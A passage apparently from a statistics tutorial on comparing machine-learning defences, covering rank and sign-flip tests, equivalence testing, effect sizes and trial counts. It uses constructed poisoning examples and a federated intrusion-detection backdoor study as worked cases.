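| 3 | +3 | 2 |
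| 1 | −4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | +4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +5 | 5 |

The only negative difference has rank 3.5, so the smaller rank sum is 3.5. Under the null hypothesis, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs are equally likely. In six of them the negative ranks add up to 3.5 or less, and in another six the positive ranks do. The p-value is 12/32 = 0.375.

The sign-flip test, a kind of permutation test, applies the same reasoning to the differences themselves. Its null hypothesis is that the two methods are interchangeable. Swapping their scores in a trial flips the sign of the difference, so under this hypothesis either sign was equally likely. The researcher calculates the mean difference for every pattern of signs and counts the patterns whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here, 10 of the 32 patterns have a mean of at least +2 or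 at most −2, so p = 10/32 = 0.31.

Thirty trials have more than a billion sign patterns, so software draws a random selection. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, draws 10,000 and calculates

p = (1 + number of draws at least as extreme) / (1 + number of draws).

The added ones prevent a p-value of zero when no draw matches the observed result, because a finite number of draws cannot justify that value. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0001.

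### When the tests disagree

The three p-values for the five trials lead to the same conclusion. The tests can disagree sharply when the differences are skewed, as they are for the filter that gains 4 points in 27 trials and collapses in the other three, losing 16:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.08 |
| Sign-flip test on the mean | 0.11 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.0009 |

The Wilcoxon test gives the three collapses the highest ranks, but their shared rank of 29 is only about twice the 14 shared by the small gains, while a loss of 16 points is four times a gain of 4. If the filter lost 36 points in each collapse instead of 16, the mean difference would be exactly zero, but the ranks and the p-value of 0.0009 would stay the same. The test would correctly reject symmetry about zero, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the filter had higher average accuracy.

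*From Zero to Hero* (2026), a study of outlier detection in tables, prefers the sign-flip test to the Wilcoxon test partly for this reason, noting that ranks lose some information about size and that the Wilcoxon test relies on symmetry. The sign-flip test also has a symmetry condition, because it treats +4 and −4 as equally likely, but skewed differences distort it less when the question is about the mean. With collapses of 36 points, the sign-flip test's p-value would be 1.

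Krishnamachari recommends the Wilcoxon test as the default for computing experiments. When the differences are normal, it needs only about 5% more trials than the t-test in large samples for the same chance of detecting a difference, and it does better than the t-test when a few differences are extreme. If symmetry is doubtful and the claim is about the median, he suggests the sign test, which only counts wins and losses. In the variant with collapses, 27 wins in 30 give a p-value below 0.00001. That is strong evidence that the filter usually wins, but the test does not measure how bad the losses are. A defence that fails badly in one trial out of ten may be unacceptable even if it wins the rest, so the researcher should choose a test that matches the claim before seeing the scores.

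All three tests also require independent differences. The 30 constructed trials meet this requirement only if the question is about this one table. If the question is about new tables, correcting for overlapping splits raises the t-test's p-value from 0.005 to 0.31, and using ranks or sign flips instead does not remove the dependence between differences.

### Ties, zeros and rounding errors

Accuracy on a test set of 100 rows can change only in steps of one percentage point, so many differences have the same size and some are exactly zero. With a mean of 2.0 points and a standard deviation of 3.61, about three of the 30 constructed differences would be zero, and most of the others would be the same size as at least one other difference.

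Ties and zeros change the distribution of the rank sum, so standard tables of Wilcoxon p-values no longer apply. SciPy has several ways to handle zeros. By default, it discards them, which leaves fewer pairs. The Pratt method ranks them with the other differences and then drops their ranks, which is more conservative. Without ties or zeros, SciPy calculates exact p-values for up to 50 pairs. With them, it checks every sign pattern for up to 13 pairs and uses a normal approximation for more. This approximation may be inaccurate for samples only slightly larger than 13 pairs. A researcher with 30 paired trials can have SciPy sample random sign patterns instead.

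The sign-flip test needs no special rule for zero differences. Flipping the sign of zero changes nothing, so keeping or discarding them gives the same p-value.

Rounding error can hide a tie in the Wilcoxon test. In the constructed example, the accuracies are 0.84 and 0.80 in trial 1, and 0.76 and 0.80 in trial 5, so both differences are 0.04 in size. A computer stores these fractions approximately and calculates the differences as 0.03999999999999992 and 0.04000000000000004. The software then ranks the loss third and the gain fourth instead of giving both 3.5, which changes the p-value from 0.375 to 0.31. SciPy's documentation has a similar example with four pairs, where rounding error changes p from 0.5 to 0.5625.

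*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) takes more care than most papers, going through every sign pattern for its seven paired seeds, discarding zero differences and giving tied differences their average rank. In one comparison, though, it ranked two differences as distinct when they agreed to 15 significant figures. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 figures, so the gap is probably rounding error. For a table of classification results, subtracting the numbers of correct predictions avoids the problem because they are whole numbers.

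### The smallest p-value a few trials can give

A Wilcoxon or sign-flip test on n paired trials gives its most extreme result when one method wins every trial. Only two of the 2ⁿ possible sign patterns are that extreme, all plus and all minus, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

| Trials | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
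| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |

With five seeds, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if the defence wins every trial by 30 points. With six seeds, the defence must win all six trials to show a significant improvement.

Some papers account for how the number of seeds limits the p-value. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) reports p = 0.00195 for most of its comparisons because its system won on all ten seeds. It notes that the test cannot distinguish a clear win from an overwhelming one with ten seeds, and it does not claim significance for its experiments with five and two seeds. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, used exact sign-flip tests on eight paired seeds. Adjusting for their six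 main comparisons lowered the strictest threshold to 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and the test needs at least eight seeds to produce a p-value below that.

The t-test has no such minimum p-value. If five differences are all close to +3, it may give p = 0.001 where the other two tests give 0.0625. That p-value is reliable only if the differences are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this. *GraphNetz* (2026), which presents a benchmarking tool for graph neural networks, applied the t-test and the Wilcoxon test to the same 18 comparisons with ten seeds, and the same ten comparisons were significant under both. The paper predicts that the tests will disagree with five seeds, yet it recommends the Wilcoxon test as the default for small samples, where that test may be unable to reach significance.

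Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is stricter. His software for analysing AI evaluations gives no intervals or p-values for fewer than 15 observations. He chose that cutoff partly because, in his simulations, it was hardest at about that size to control false alarms without missing real differences.

### Six seeds on three intrusion-detection datasets

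An intrusion-detection system classifies records of network traffic as harmless or as some type of attack. In *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), ten workers train such a system together, and normally up to two of them are corrupt. The corrupt workers reverse the direction of their updates and plant a backdoor. They add a fixed amount, called a trigger, to the first few features of some rows and train the model to classify those rows as harmless.

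Tusar and Sazid tested defences that rely on trusted data, here at least 1,024 clean rows that the server holds and no worker has seen. FLTrust, an established defence, gives more weight to updates that point in the same direction as an update computed from the trusted rows. Their own defence, RepGuard, trains a small reference model on the trusted rows and compares each worker's model with it on internal features, outputs and accuracy. RepGuard then keeps the most similar workers and mixes their updates with the reference model's.

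The experiments used six seeds per setting on three tabular datasets and fixed several faults common in earlier work. Features were rescaled using only the training rows, the trusted rows were kept separate from the workers' data, and the defences were not given the attacker's trigger. The main comparison used a strong trigger. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, which combines how many cases of that class the model finds with how often its predictions of that class are right.

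| Dataset | Attack success: plain averaging | Attack success: FLTrust | Attack success: RepGuard | Macro-F1: FLTrust | Macro-F1: RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 97% | 0.626 | 0.683 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 33% | about 100% | about 100% | 0.299 | 0.349 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 59% | 57% | 0.171 | 0.179 |

On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, RepGuard classified traffic better than FLTrust (p = 0.040 in a paired t-test), but neither stopped the backdoor. On NF-ToN-IoT, the undefended model had the lowest attack success rate, which Tusar and Sazid attribute to the model being a poor classifier. The defences reduced a strong backdoor only on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2. RepGuard+, a variant of RepGuard, had the lowest attack success rate there (40%), but its lead over FLTrust was not significant (p = 0.20).

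The strength of the trigger affected attack success more than the choice of defence did. With a weak trigger on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attack success was 10% for RepGuard, 23% for FLTrust and 40% for plain averaging. When the trigger was at least four times as large, attack success was close to 100% for all three. Giving RepGuard the attacker's trigger, which a real server would not have, lowered attack success from 49% to 12%. Tusar and Sazid conclude that earlier reports of near-zero attack success against defences of this kind depended on such knowledge.

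Another experiment used a moderate trigger and varied how unevenly the traffic types were spread over the workers. In the most uneven setting, attack success was 48% against RepGuard (standard deviation 31 points) and 86% against FLTrust (standard deviation 15 points). The paired t-test gave p = 0.008 and the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.06.

This disagreement arises largely because the p-values of a rank test move in coarse steps. With six pairs and no ties, the only two-sided Wilcoxon p-values below 0.2 are 0.031, 0.063, 0.094 and 0.156. A value of 0.063 means that RepGuard either lost on one seed, by the smallest margin of the six, or tied exactly on one seed and won the other five. Even a slight loss on one seed pushes the p-value above 0.05, and winning all six by a huge margin could not have brought it below 0.031.

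The t-test uses the size of the 38-point gap. Its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 61 points, so RepGuard probably reduced attack success in this setting, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The t-test is also less reliable here because rates between 0% and 100% with a spread this wide are unlikely to be normally distributed. When the traffic types were spread almost evenly, RepGuard's advantage shrank to 4 points (94% against 98%).

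Tusar and Sazid's initial pilot, with only three seeds, suggested a much larger and statistically significant gap on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, but that finding disappeared with six. A Wilcoxon test on three pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so of their two tests only the t-test could have given a significant result in the pilot. In the most uneven setting on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, attack success against RepGuard rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six. The datasets were not small (they sampled about a million rows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018), so this instability came mostly from the training runs and the division of data among workers, not from a shortage of test rows. Six seeds are still few, and the study used one small type of neural network and one type of trigger.

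### A non-significant difference can hide a cost

Tusar and Sazid also tested an attacker who knew about RepGuard and trained the backdoored model to look harmless to it. The attack succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary attack (p = 0.90), and they concluded that the adaptive attacker did no better. But if the p-value comes from their paired t-test, the 95% interval on the difference extends about 20 points in either direction, so their six seeds could not rule out an attacker who raised the success rate by 15 points. A second experiment supports their conclusion better. They varied how hard the attacker tried to evade the defence over a 40-fold range, and the success rate stayed between 39% and 44%.

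Claims that a defence does not reduce performance on clean data often have the same flaw. Suppose that, in the constructed example without an attack, trimmed mean scores an average of 0.3 points lower than plain averaging, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The t-test gives p = 0.18 after 30 trials, but p = 0.61 after only five trials with the same mean and spread. The p-value is higher only because there are fewer trials, so a high p-value is not evidence that the defence matches the baseline.

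Mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect is common in other fields too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

An experiment cannot show that a defence loses no accuracy at all on clean data, but it can show that any loss is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that a user would accept as equal, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least δ in either direction. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug research, where a company must show that a generic drug behaves like the original.

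The calculation is the paired t-test with zero replaced by each end of the margin:

t_lower = (d̄ + δ) / SE and t_upper = (d̄ − δ) / SE.

The methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if t_lower > 1.699 and t_upper < −1.699, where 1.699 is the one-sided 5% multiplier for 30 trials. The first condition rearranges to d̄ − 1.699 × SE > −δ, so the lower end of the 90% confidence interval around d̄ must be above −δ. Similarly, the second condition requires the upper end to be below +δ. The two tests are therefore equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ.

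A 90% interval is enough because the true difference can lie beyond only one end of the margin, so the probability of an error is at most 5%. Krishnamachari uses the stricter 95% interval.

For the constructed clean-data trials, suppose the margin is 1 point, or one test row in 100. The standard error is 1.2/√30 = 0.22, so t_lower is 0.7/0.219 = 3.20 and t_upper is −1.3/0.219 = −5.93. The 90% interval is

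−0.3 ± 1.699 × 0.219, or −0.67 to 0.07.

This lies inside the margin, so on this table trimmed mean is equivalent to plain averaging without an attack.

After the correction for repeated splits, the defence no longer passes the test for new tables. The standard error becomes 1.2 × √(1/30 + 0.25) = 0.64 and the 90% interval becomes −1.39 to 0.79, which extends beyond the margin, so a true loss of more than a point remains possible. Even with unlimited trials, the interval would reach down to −1.29. With 30 trials on a table of about 1,250 similar rows, the lower end would be −0.99, which just passes.

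Someone deciding whether to install a defence usually cares only whether it lowers clean accuracy. A non-inferiority test checks only the lower end of the interval, so a defence does not fail for improving clean accuracy by two points. Using this test leaves both verdicts in the constructed example unchanged.

The verdict depends heavily on the margin. A researcher could get a pass by choosing a margin of 1.5 points after seeing the corrected interval. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compared language model designs, found 5 of its 10 pairs of designs equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in its measure of error and all 10 with a margin of 0.03. Lakens recommends setting the margin in advance. When there is no practical reason for a particular value, he allows the smallest effect that the researcher has the resources to detect. This fallback suits defence evaluations poorly,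 because it gives researchers with few trials a wide margin. A practical margin doesn't depend on the number of seeds. For example, a hospital can base it on whether losing one correct diagnosis in 100 is acceptable.

### How many runs an equivalence claim takes

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, studied how often a truly equivalent method passes such a test. They started from an earlier experiment by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one. The methods differed by 0.0056 on average. With a margin of 0.01, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33 and a 90% interval of −0.032 to 0.043, nearly four times as wide as the range from −0.01 to 0.01.

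The experiment had almost no chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. With two runs per method, the standard error was 0.0080 and the multiplier is 2.92, so the interval would have run from −0.023 to 0.023 even if the observed means had been identical. When Knopov and Shvai simulated two equally good methods with the same spread, the test certified equivalence in about 3% of the experiments with two runs per method.

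For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of certifying two truly equal methods, they give the formula

n ≥ 2s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²,

where n is the number of runs per method and s is the standard deviation between runs. With s = 0.0080 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 11 runs, and an adjustment for small samples raises it to 12. Halving the margin to 0.005 would take 45. Twelve runs are enough only if the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, about 42 would be necessary. These numbers are also rough, because s comes from two runs per method, and the plausible range for the first figure runs from 4 runs to thousands.

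In a paired design, the variance of the paired differences, s_d², replaces 2s². Based on the constructed clean-data results, the test would need about 13 trials if trimmed mean truly performed as well as the baseline, and about 19 if it were truly 0.3 points worse. These numbers apply only to this one table.

Knopov and Shvai then applied the test to existing collections of models trained many times. Their results include an example of each of the four outcomes Lakens distinguishes. The differences are in accuracy points, the margin is 1 point, and each pair shares a seed. MNLI and RTE test whether one text follows from another.

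| Outcome | Comparison | Pairs | Mean difference | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent, no difference detected | Two optimisers for a small image model | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 |
| Equivalent, with a small real difference | Two learning rates on MNLI | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Different, not equivalent | Two learning rates on RTE | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 |
| Undetermined | Shorter and longer pretraining on RTE | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 |

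Reporting only whether p was below 0.05 would put the first and last rows in the same category, although the last is consistent with a difference of nine points. RTE has only 277 test examples, and accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Certifying that two methods are within one point of each other on RTE would take 636 runs per method. The result in the first row also depends on having enough pairs. With all ten pairs, the test certified the two optimisers as equivalent, but when Knopov and Shvai tried every possible subset of two pairs, only 4% of the subsets gave that result.

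They recommend estimating the spread, s, from a pilot of four to six runs per method before the main experiment, but a pilot can easily understate it. In a test on 1,000 image models trained with different seeds, about two-thirds of five-run pilots led to an experiment that was too small, and the chance of certifying equivalence was 60% to 66% instead of 80%. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised that chance to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

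The formula also does not protect against rare collapses. If a filter loses nothing on clean data in 90% of trials but loses 20 points in the other 10%, its average loss is 2 points, twice the margin. Yet a five-trial experiment would often include no collapse, and the filter would then usually pass the equivalence test, so the rate of false certifications would exceed the 5% limit. Knopov and Shvai therefore advise checking the individual runs for such failures before testing their mean, and treating the frequency of failures as a separate result.

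## Measuring how large the difference is

A p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough trials, a lead of a tenth of a point will produce a tiny p-value, while a lead of ten points over three trials may not. Krishnamachari therefore recommends reporting the difference in natural units first, then the relative difference, the confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds and, last, the test. For accuracy, the natural unit is the percentage point, so a report on the constructed example would begin with trimmed mean's lead of 2.0 points.

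Relative differences are easy to misread because they depend on what the researcher divides by. Under attack, plain averaging scored 80% accuracy and trimmed mean 82%. The difference is 2.5% of the baseline's accuracy, but it is also a 10% cut in errors, from 20 to 18 wrong predictions per 100 test rows. Unless a paper reports both accuracies, a claim that a method "improves on an 80% baseline by 10%" could mean a new accuracy of 90%, 88% or 82%.

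### The share of lost accuracy recovered

A gain of two points is most of what a defence could win back if the attack cost three points, and very little if it cost thirty. The recovered share allows for this:

recovered share = (defended − attacked) / (clean − attacked).

Here "clean" and "attacked" are the undefended model's accuracy without and with the attack, and "defended" is the defended model's accuracy under attack. If plain averaging scores 85% without the attack in the constructed example, the attack lowers accuracy by 5 points and trimmed mean recovers 2 of them, so the recovered share is 40%.

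The ratio becomes unstable when the attack does little harm, because the denominator is then close to zero:

| Clean | Attacked | Defended | Damage | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 81.0 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 200% |
| 80.2 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 0.2 | 1,000% |
| 79.8 | 80.0 | 82.0 | −0.2 | −1,000% |

The defence gains two points in every row. Clean accuracy differs by less than half a point between the last two rows, which is well within the noise of 30 trials. If the damage has a standard deviation of 3.6 points across trials, its average over 30 trials is uncertain by about ±1.35 points. When the average damage is 5 points, this uncertainty alone means the recovered share could be anywhere from 31% to 55%. When the average damage is 1 point, the interval for the damage includes zero, so the share could be anything above 85% or a large negative number.

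Calculating the ratio for each trial and then averaging makes the problem worse. Even with an average damage of 5 points, the attack would fail to lower accuracy in about one trial in twelve, and the ratio for such a trial is negative or undefined. Dividing the average gain by the average damage is safer. For a confidence interval, the researcher can bootstrap whole trials, keeping each trial's three scores together, and recalculate the ratio for every resample. If the damage is near zero in some resamples, the paper should report the gain in points instead of the ratio.

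A defence can also recover a high share of the lost accuracy when little was lost. Khan and colleagues found that FedRecover fully restored an MNIST model, but the attack had lowered that model's accuracy by only about two points. A defence that lowers clean accuracy may be unable to reach 100%. Without an attack, trimmed mean scores 0.3 points below plain averaging, so even if it blocked the attack entirely, it would recover only 4.7 of the 5 points, or 94%.

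Researchers can calculate the same share for attack success, but they need the success rate against an undefended model. Abad and colleagues found that many papers on backdoor defences omit this rate.

### Three versions of Cohen's d

Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by a standard deviation, which removes the units. Researchers use the same name for several versions that differ in which standard deviation they use. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) distinguishes these versions with subscripts.

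For two independent groups of runs, the denominator is the pooled standard deviation,

s_pooled = √( ((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the two methods' scores. For paired trials there are two common choices. The denominator of d_av is the root mean square of the two methods' standard deviations, and the denominator of d_z is the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the constructed example, they give

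d_av = 2.0 / √((5.0² + 4.0²)/2) = 2.0 / 4.53 = 0.44

d_z = 2.0 / 3.61 = 0.55.

With equal numbers of runs, the independent-groups d equals d_av. Lakens defines d_av with the plain average of the two standard deviations, which is 4.5 here and also gives 0.44. The two definitions differ noticeably only when one method's results vary much more than the other's.

The difference between d_z and d_av depends on the correlation r between the methods' scores. If both methods have the same standard deviation, d_z equals d_av divided by √(2(1 − r)), so d_z is larger when r exceeds 0.5. Lakens gives an example with ten pairs of film ratings that differ by one point on average. For the same twenty ratings, d is 1.13 if twenty people gave one rating each, and d_z is 1.50 if ten people rated both films.

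All versions overstate the true value in small samples. The usual correction multiplies d by

1 − 3/(4df − 1),

where df, the degrees of freedom, is n − 1 for d_z and n₁ + n₂ − 2 for independent groups. With 30 paired trials the factor is 0.974, and d_z falls from 0.55 to 0.54. With five trials it is 0.80, and with three it is 0.57. Lakens notes that the correction does not remove the bias of d_av completely.

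Since the paired t statistic is the mean difference divided by s_d/√n,

t = d_z × √n.

In the example, 0.555 × √30 = 3.04, the value that the t-test gave. The number of trials therefore affects t but not, on average, d_z (apart from the small-sample bias). More trials do make d_z more precise. Its rough standard error is

√( 1/n + d_z²/(2n) ),

where the first term comes from the uncertainty of the mean and the second from that of the standard deviation. For 30 trials this is 0.196, and the 95% interval is 0.555 ± 1.96 × 0.196, or 0.17 to 0.94.

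That interval applies only to the 500 rows of this table. The corrected interval for new tables runs from −1.92 to 5.92 points, and dividing its ends by 3.61 gives −0.53 to 1.64.

### Less noise, larger d

The main objection to d is that the experimenter controls much of the noise in its denominator. Suppose the researcher in the constructed example has a larger table and still trains on 400 rows, but tests on 400 instead of 100. Suppose also that the random choice of test rows accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in the paired differences. Testing on four times as many rows cuts that part to 2.25, so s_d falls from 3.61 to 2.5 points. As a result, d_z rises from 0.55 to 0.80 even though trimmed mean is no better than before.

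Pairing has a similar effect. The table shows the same two-point lead in four designs:

| Design | s_d | d_z | d_av |
|---|---|---|---|
| As run: 100 test rows, r = 0.7 | 3.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No pairing, r = 0 | 6.40 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Tighter pairing, r = 0.9 | 2.24 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 400 test rows | 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The value of d_av does not depend on the pairing, which is a good reason to prefer it for describing results, but it still rises with the size of the test set. A researcher can make both effect sizes much larger by keeping one split for all trials and changing only the initialisation. For a logistic regression, which barely depends on its starting point, they would be extremely large.

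Simpson's *Princesses are bigger than Elephants* makes this objection to league tables of teaching methods. It compares d to the share of a photograph that an elephant fills, which depends on the lens and the photographer's distance as well as on the elephant. Similarly, the choice of test, comparison group and sample changes d even when the teaching stays the same. In one trial of a numeracy programme, d was 0.21 against ordinary lessons and about −0.05 against other one-to-one tuition of equal length. A defence paper can also inflate d by choosing a weak baseline, although that inflates the difference in points as well.

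Standardising two differences can reverse which one is larger. In two experiments with five paired seeds each, Xu and colleagues measured how much more a defence called NAD reduced accuracy under one training schedule than under another. The differences were 8.03 points (interval 6.54 to 9.53) and 8.49 points (6.55 to 10.43). If these are 95% t intervals, d_z is about 6.7 for the first and 5.4 for the second, so the smaller difference has the larger d_z. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size?*, describes a case in psychology where this probably misled a field. In a reaction-time task, the effect was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones, but older adults' responses varied more, so d was 0.58 for them and 0.83 for the younger adults.

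Dropping trials with poor results also raises d. The filter that gains 4 points in 27 trials and loses 16 in the other three has a d_z of 0.33. Without those three trials, the differences are all identical, so their standard deviation is zero and d_z is infinite.

### Cohen's labels, and where d still helps

Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced d, suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. By these labels, trimmed mean's two-point lead is medium with 100 test rows, large with 400, and closer to small without pairing. The 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.94 includes all three values.

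Lakens calls the benchmarks arbitrary and would use them only for findings too novel to compare with anything else. He points out that a treatment that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal. Baguley advises against the labels altogether, while Krishnamachari accepts them as rough guides. There is little reason to use them for defences, since accuracy and attack success already have units that a user can compare with a practical margin.

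Standardising is more useful when studies measure similar things in different units. One study of poisoned regression might report errors in dollars of house price and another in days of hospital stay, so comparing them requires a unit-free measure. The researcher should then say which d they used and check that the test sets and the pairing are comparable. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of word and colour associations, reports both d_z and d_av where it can, because the two divide by different standard deviations. Lakens generally recommends reporting d_av, since readers can calculate d_z from t and the number of pairs.

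The other main use of effect sizes is planning experiments. The power of a paired t-test depends on d_z and the number of trials, so d_z's dependence on noise is useful here. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) suggests dividing the smallest difference worth detecting by the expected standard deviation. Copying d from an earlier paper is riskier, because that paper's design may have been less noisy. Simpson looked at 32 large evaluations from one British education funder, and in every one the effect was smaller than the evaluation was designed to detect. The average effect was under two-fifths of that size.

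### Checking a published d

The link between d and t also makes it possible to check a paper's numbers. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) lists the conversions. For paired tests, d_z = t/√n, and for independent groups,

d = t × √( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) ).

In their intrusion-detection evaluation, Tusar and Sazid report that FLTrust reduced attack success from 99.9% to 58.6% (p = 0.0007, d = 3.1). They used six paired seeds but do not say which version of d they calculated.

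If the d of 3.1 is d_z, then t = 3.1 × √6 = 7.6, which gives p = 0.0006 with five degrees of freedom. A d of 3.05, which also rounds to 3.1, gives p = 0.0007, so the numbers are consistent with d_z.

The paper's d of 3.1 is almost certainly d_z, because a d_av of 3.1 would not match the reported p-value. The undefended success rates average 99.9%, so they can barely vary, and nearly all the spread in the differences comes from FLTrust. In that situation d_av is √2 times d_z. A d_av of 3.1 would therefore mean a d_z of 2.2, a t of 5.4 and a p-value of about 0.003, four times the reported one.

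From this, a reader can calculate the 95% t interval, which the paper does not report for this comparison. The standard deviation of the differences is 41.3/3.1 = 13.3 points, so the interval for the reduction in attack success runs from about 27 to 55 points. After the small-sample correction, d_z is 2.6, more than three times Cohen's threshold for a large effect, but the backdoor still worked 59% of the time.

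Dividing t by √n gives the wrong d_z if t includes the correction for repeated splits. In the constructed example, the corrected t is 1.04, and dividing it by √30 gives a d_z of 0.19. Multiplying it by √(1/30 + 0.25) gives the correct value, 0.55.

### The probability that the defence wins a trial

Readers who find standard deviations hard to picture may prefer to know how often the defence scores higher than the baseline. The simplest estimate is the share of paired trials in which it did. If the paired differences are normally distributed, the probability that the defence scores higher in a given trial is Φ(d_z), the share of the standard normal distribution below d_z. For the constructed example, this is Φ(0.555), or 71%.

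Bouthillier and colleagues built a decision rule on this probability. The researcher counts the share of paired wins, puts a percentile bootstrap interval around it by resampling the pairs, and applies two conditions:

- The result is statistically significant if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5.
- It is meaningful if the upper end is above a threshold, for which they recommend 0.75.

"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" (Bouthillier et al., 2021) measures the difference between two methods as the probability that one outperforms the other on a random data split. It concludes that a method is better only if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. The paper uses 0.75 because that value separated published improvements from benchmark noise on its five tasks. In its simulations with 50 splits, the rule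 raised a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons and missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements. The common rule of requiring the average gain to exceed a fixed threshold missed about 90%.

Suppose that trimmed mean won 20 of the 30 constructed trials, lost 7 and tied 3, which is about what its mean and standard deviation imply. The share of wins is 0.67, with a bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.83. The lower end does not exceed 0.5, so the result is inconclusive under the rule, even though the paired t-test gave p = 0.005. This is partly because counting wins ignores their size, and partly because the formula of Bouthillier and colleagues counts a tie as a failure to win. If each tie counts as half a win, the share is 0.72, the interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.87, and trimmed mean meets both conditions. Since ties are common with 100 test rows, a paper on small tables should state how it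 counts them.

The condition on the upper end is also weak. It requires only that the data be compatible with a probability above 0.75, and a wide interval from a small experiment can easily include such values.

The probability of winning depends on d_z, so the same objection applies to it. Testing on 400 rows would raise it from 71% to 79%, past the threshold. Like the sign test, it also ignores the size of the losses, so a paper should report the mean difference as well. Alparslan reports the average difference across his 30 datasets and the number of datasets that favor each method, with a separate column for ties.

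### Vargha and Delaney's A and Cliff's delta

When runs are not paired, a researcher can compare every run of the first method with every run of the second. Vargha and Delaney's A is the share of these comparisons that the first method wins, with ties counting as half. Cliff's delta is the share it wins minus the share it loses. Delta equals 2A − 1, so the two measures are equivalent. An A of 0.5 or a delta of 0 means that neither method tends to score higher.

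The five constructed trials listed earlier gave plain averaging scores of 84, 73, 81, 86 and 76, and trimmed mean scores of 80, 78, 84, 88 and 80. That makes 25 comparisons:

| Trimmed mean's score | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 78 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 84 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 88 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 1 | 10 |

So A = (14 + 0.5)/25 = 0.58 and delta = (14 − 10)/25 = 0.16. Trimmed mean won four of the five paired trials, or 80%, but A is lower because it also compares scores from different splits, and plain averaging on a lucky split can beat trimmed mean on an unlucky one. For all 30 trials, assuming normally distributed scores, A is about 0.62, while the chance that trimmed mean wins a paired trial is 71%. The paired figure suits a claim about two methods on the same data, and A suits runs that share nothing, such as scores from two separate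 papers.

A and delta use only the order of the scores, so one extreme run cannot distort them. However, once the two sets of scores no longer overlap, a wider gap between them does not change either measure. If attack success is 100% in every undefended run, a defence that lowers it to 99% every time and one that lowers it to zero both have an A of 1 for lower attack success.

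## How many trials are enough, and what 30 to 100 can show

The number of trials an experiment needs depends on how noisy the paired differences are and on the smallest difference the researcher cares about. For a t-test, a short formula relates these two quantities to the number of trials.

### The formula for a paired comparison

A paired t-test with many trials finds a difference significant when the observed mean exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. The observed mean varies from one experiment to the next, with a standard deviation of one standard error around the true difference Δ. For it to exceed the 1.96 mark in 80% of experiments, Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So Δ must be at least 2.80 × s_d/√n, and therefore

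n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) × s_d / Δ )² ≈ 7.85 / d_z²,

where d_z is now the true difference divided by s_d. Krishnamachari rounds 7.85 up to 8. The formula ignores the larger t multiplier, and adding two trials makes up for that.

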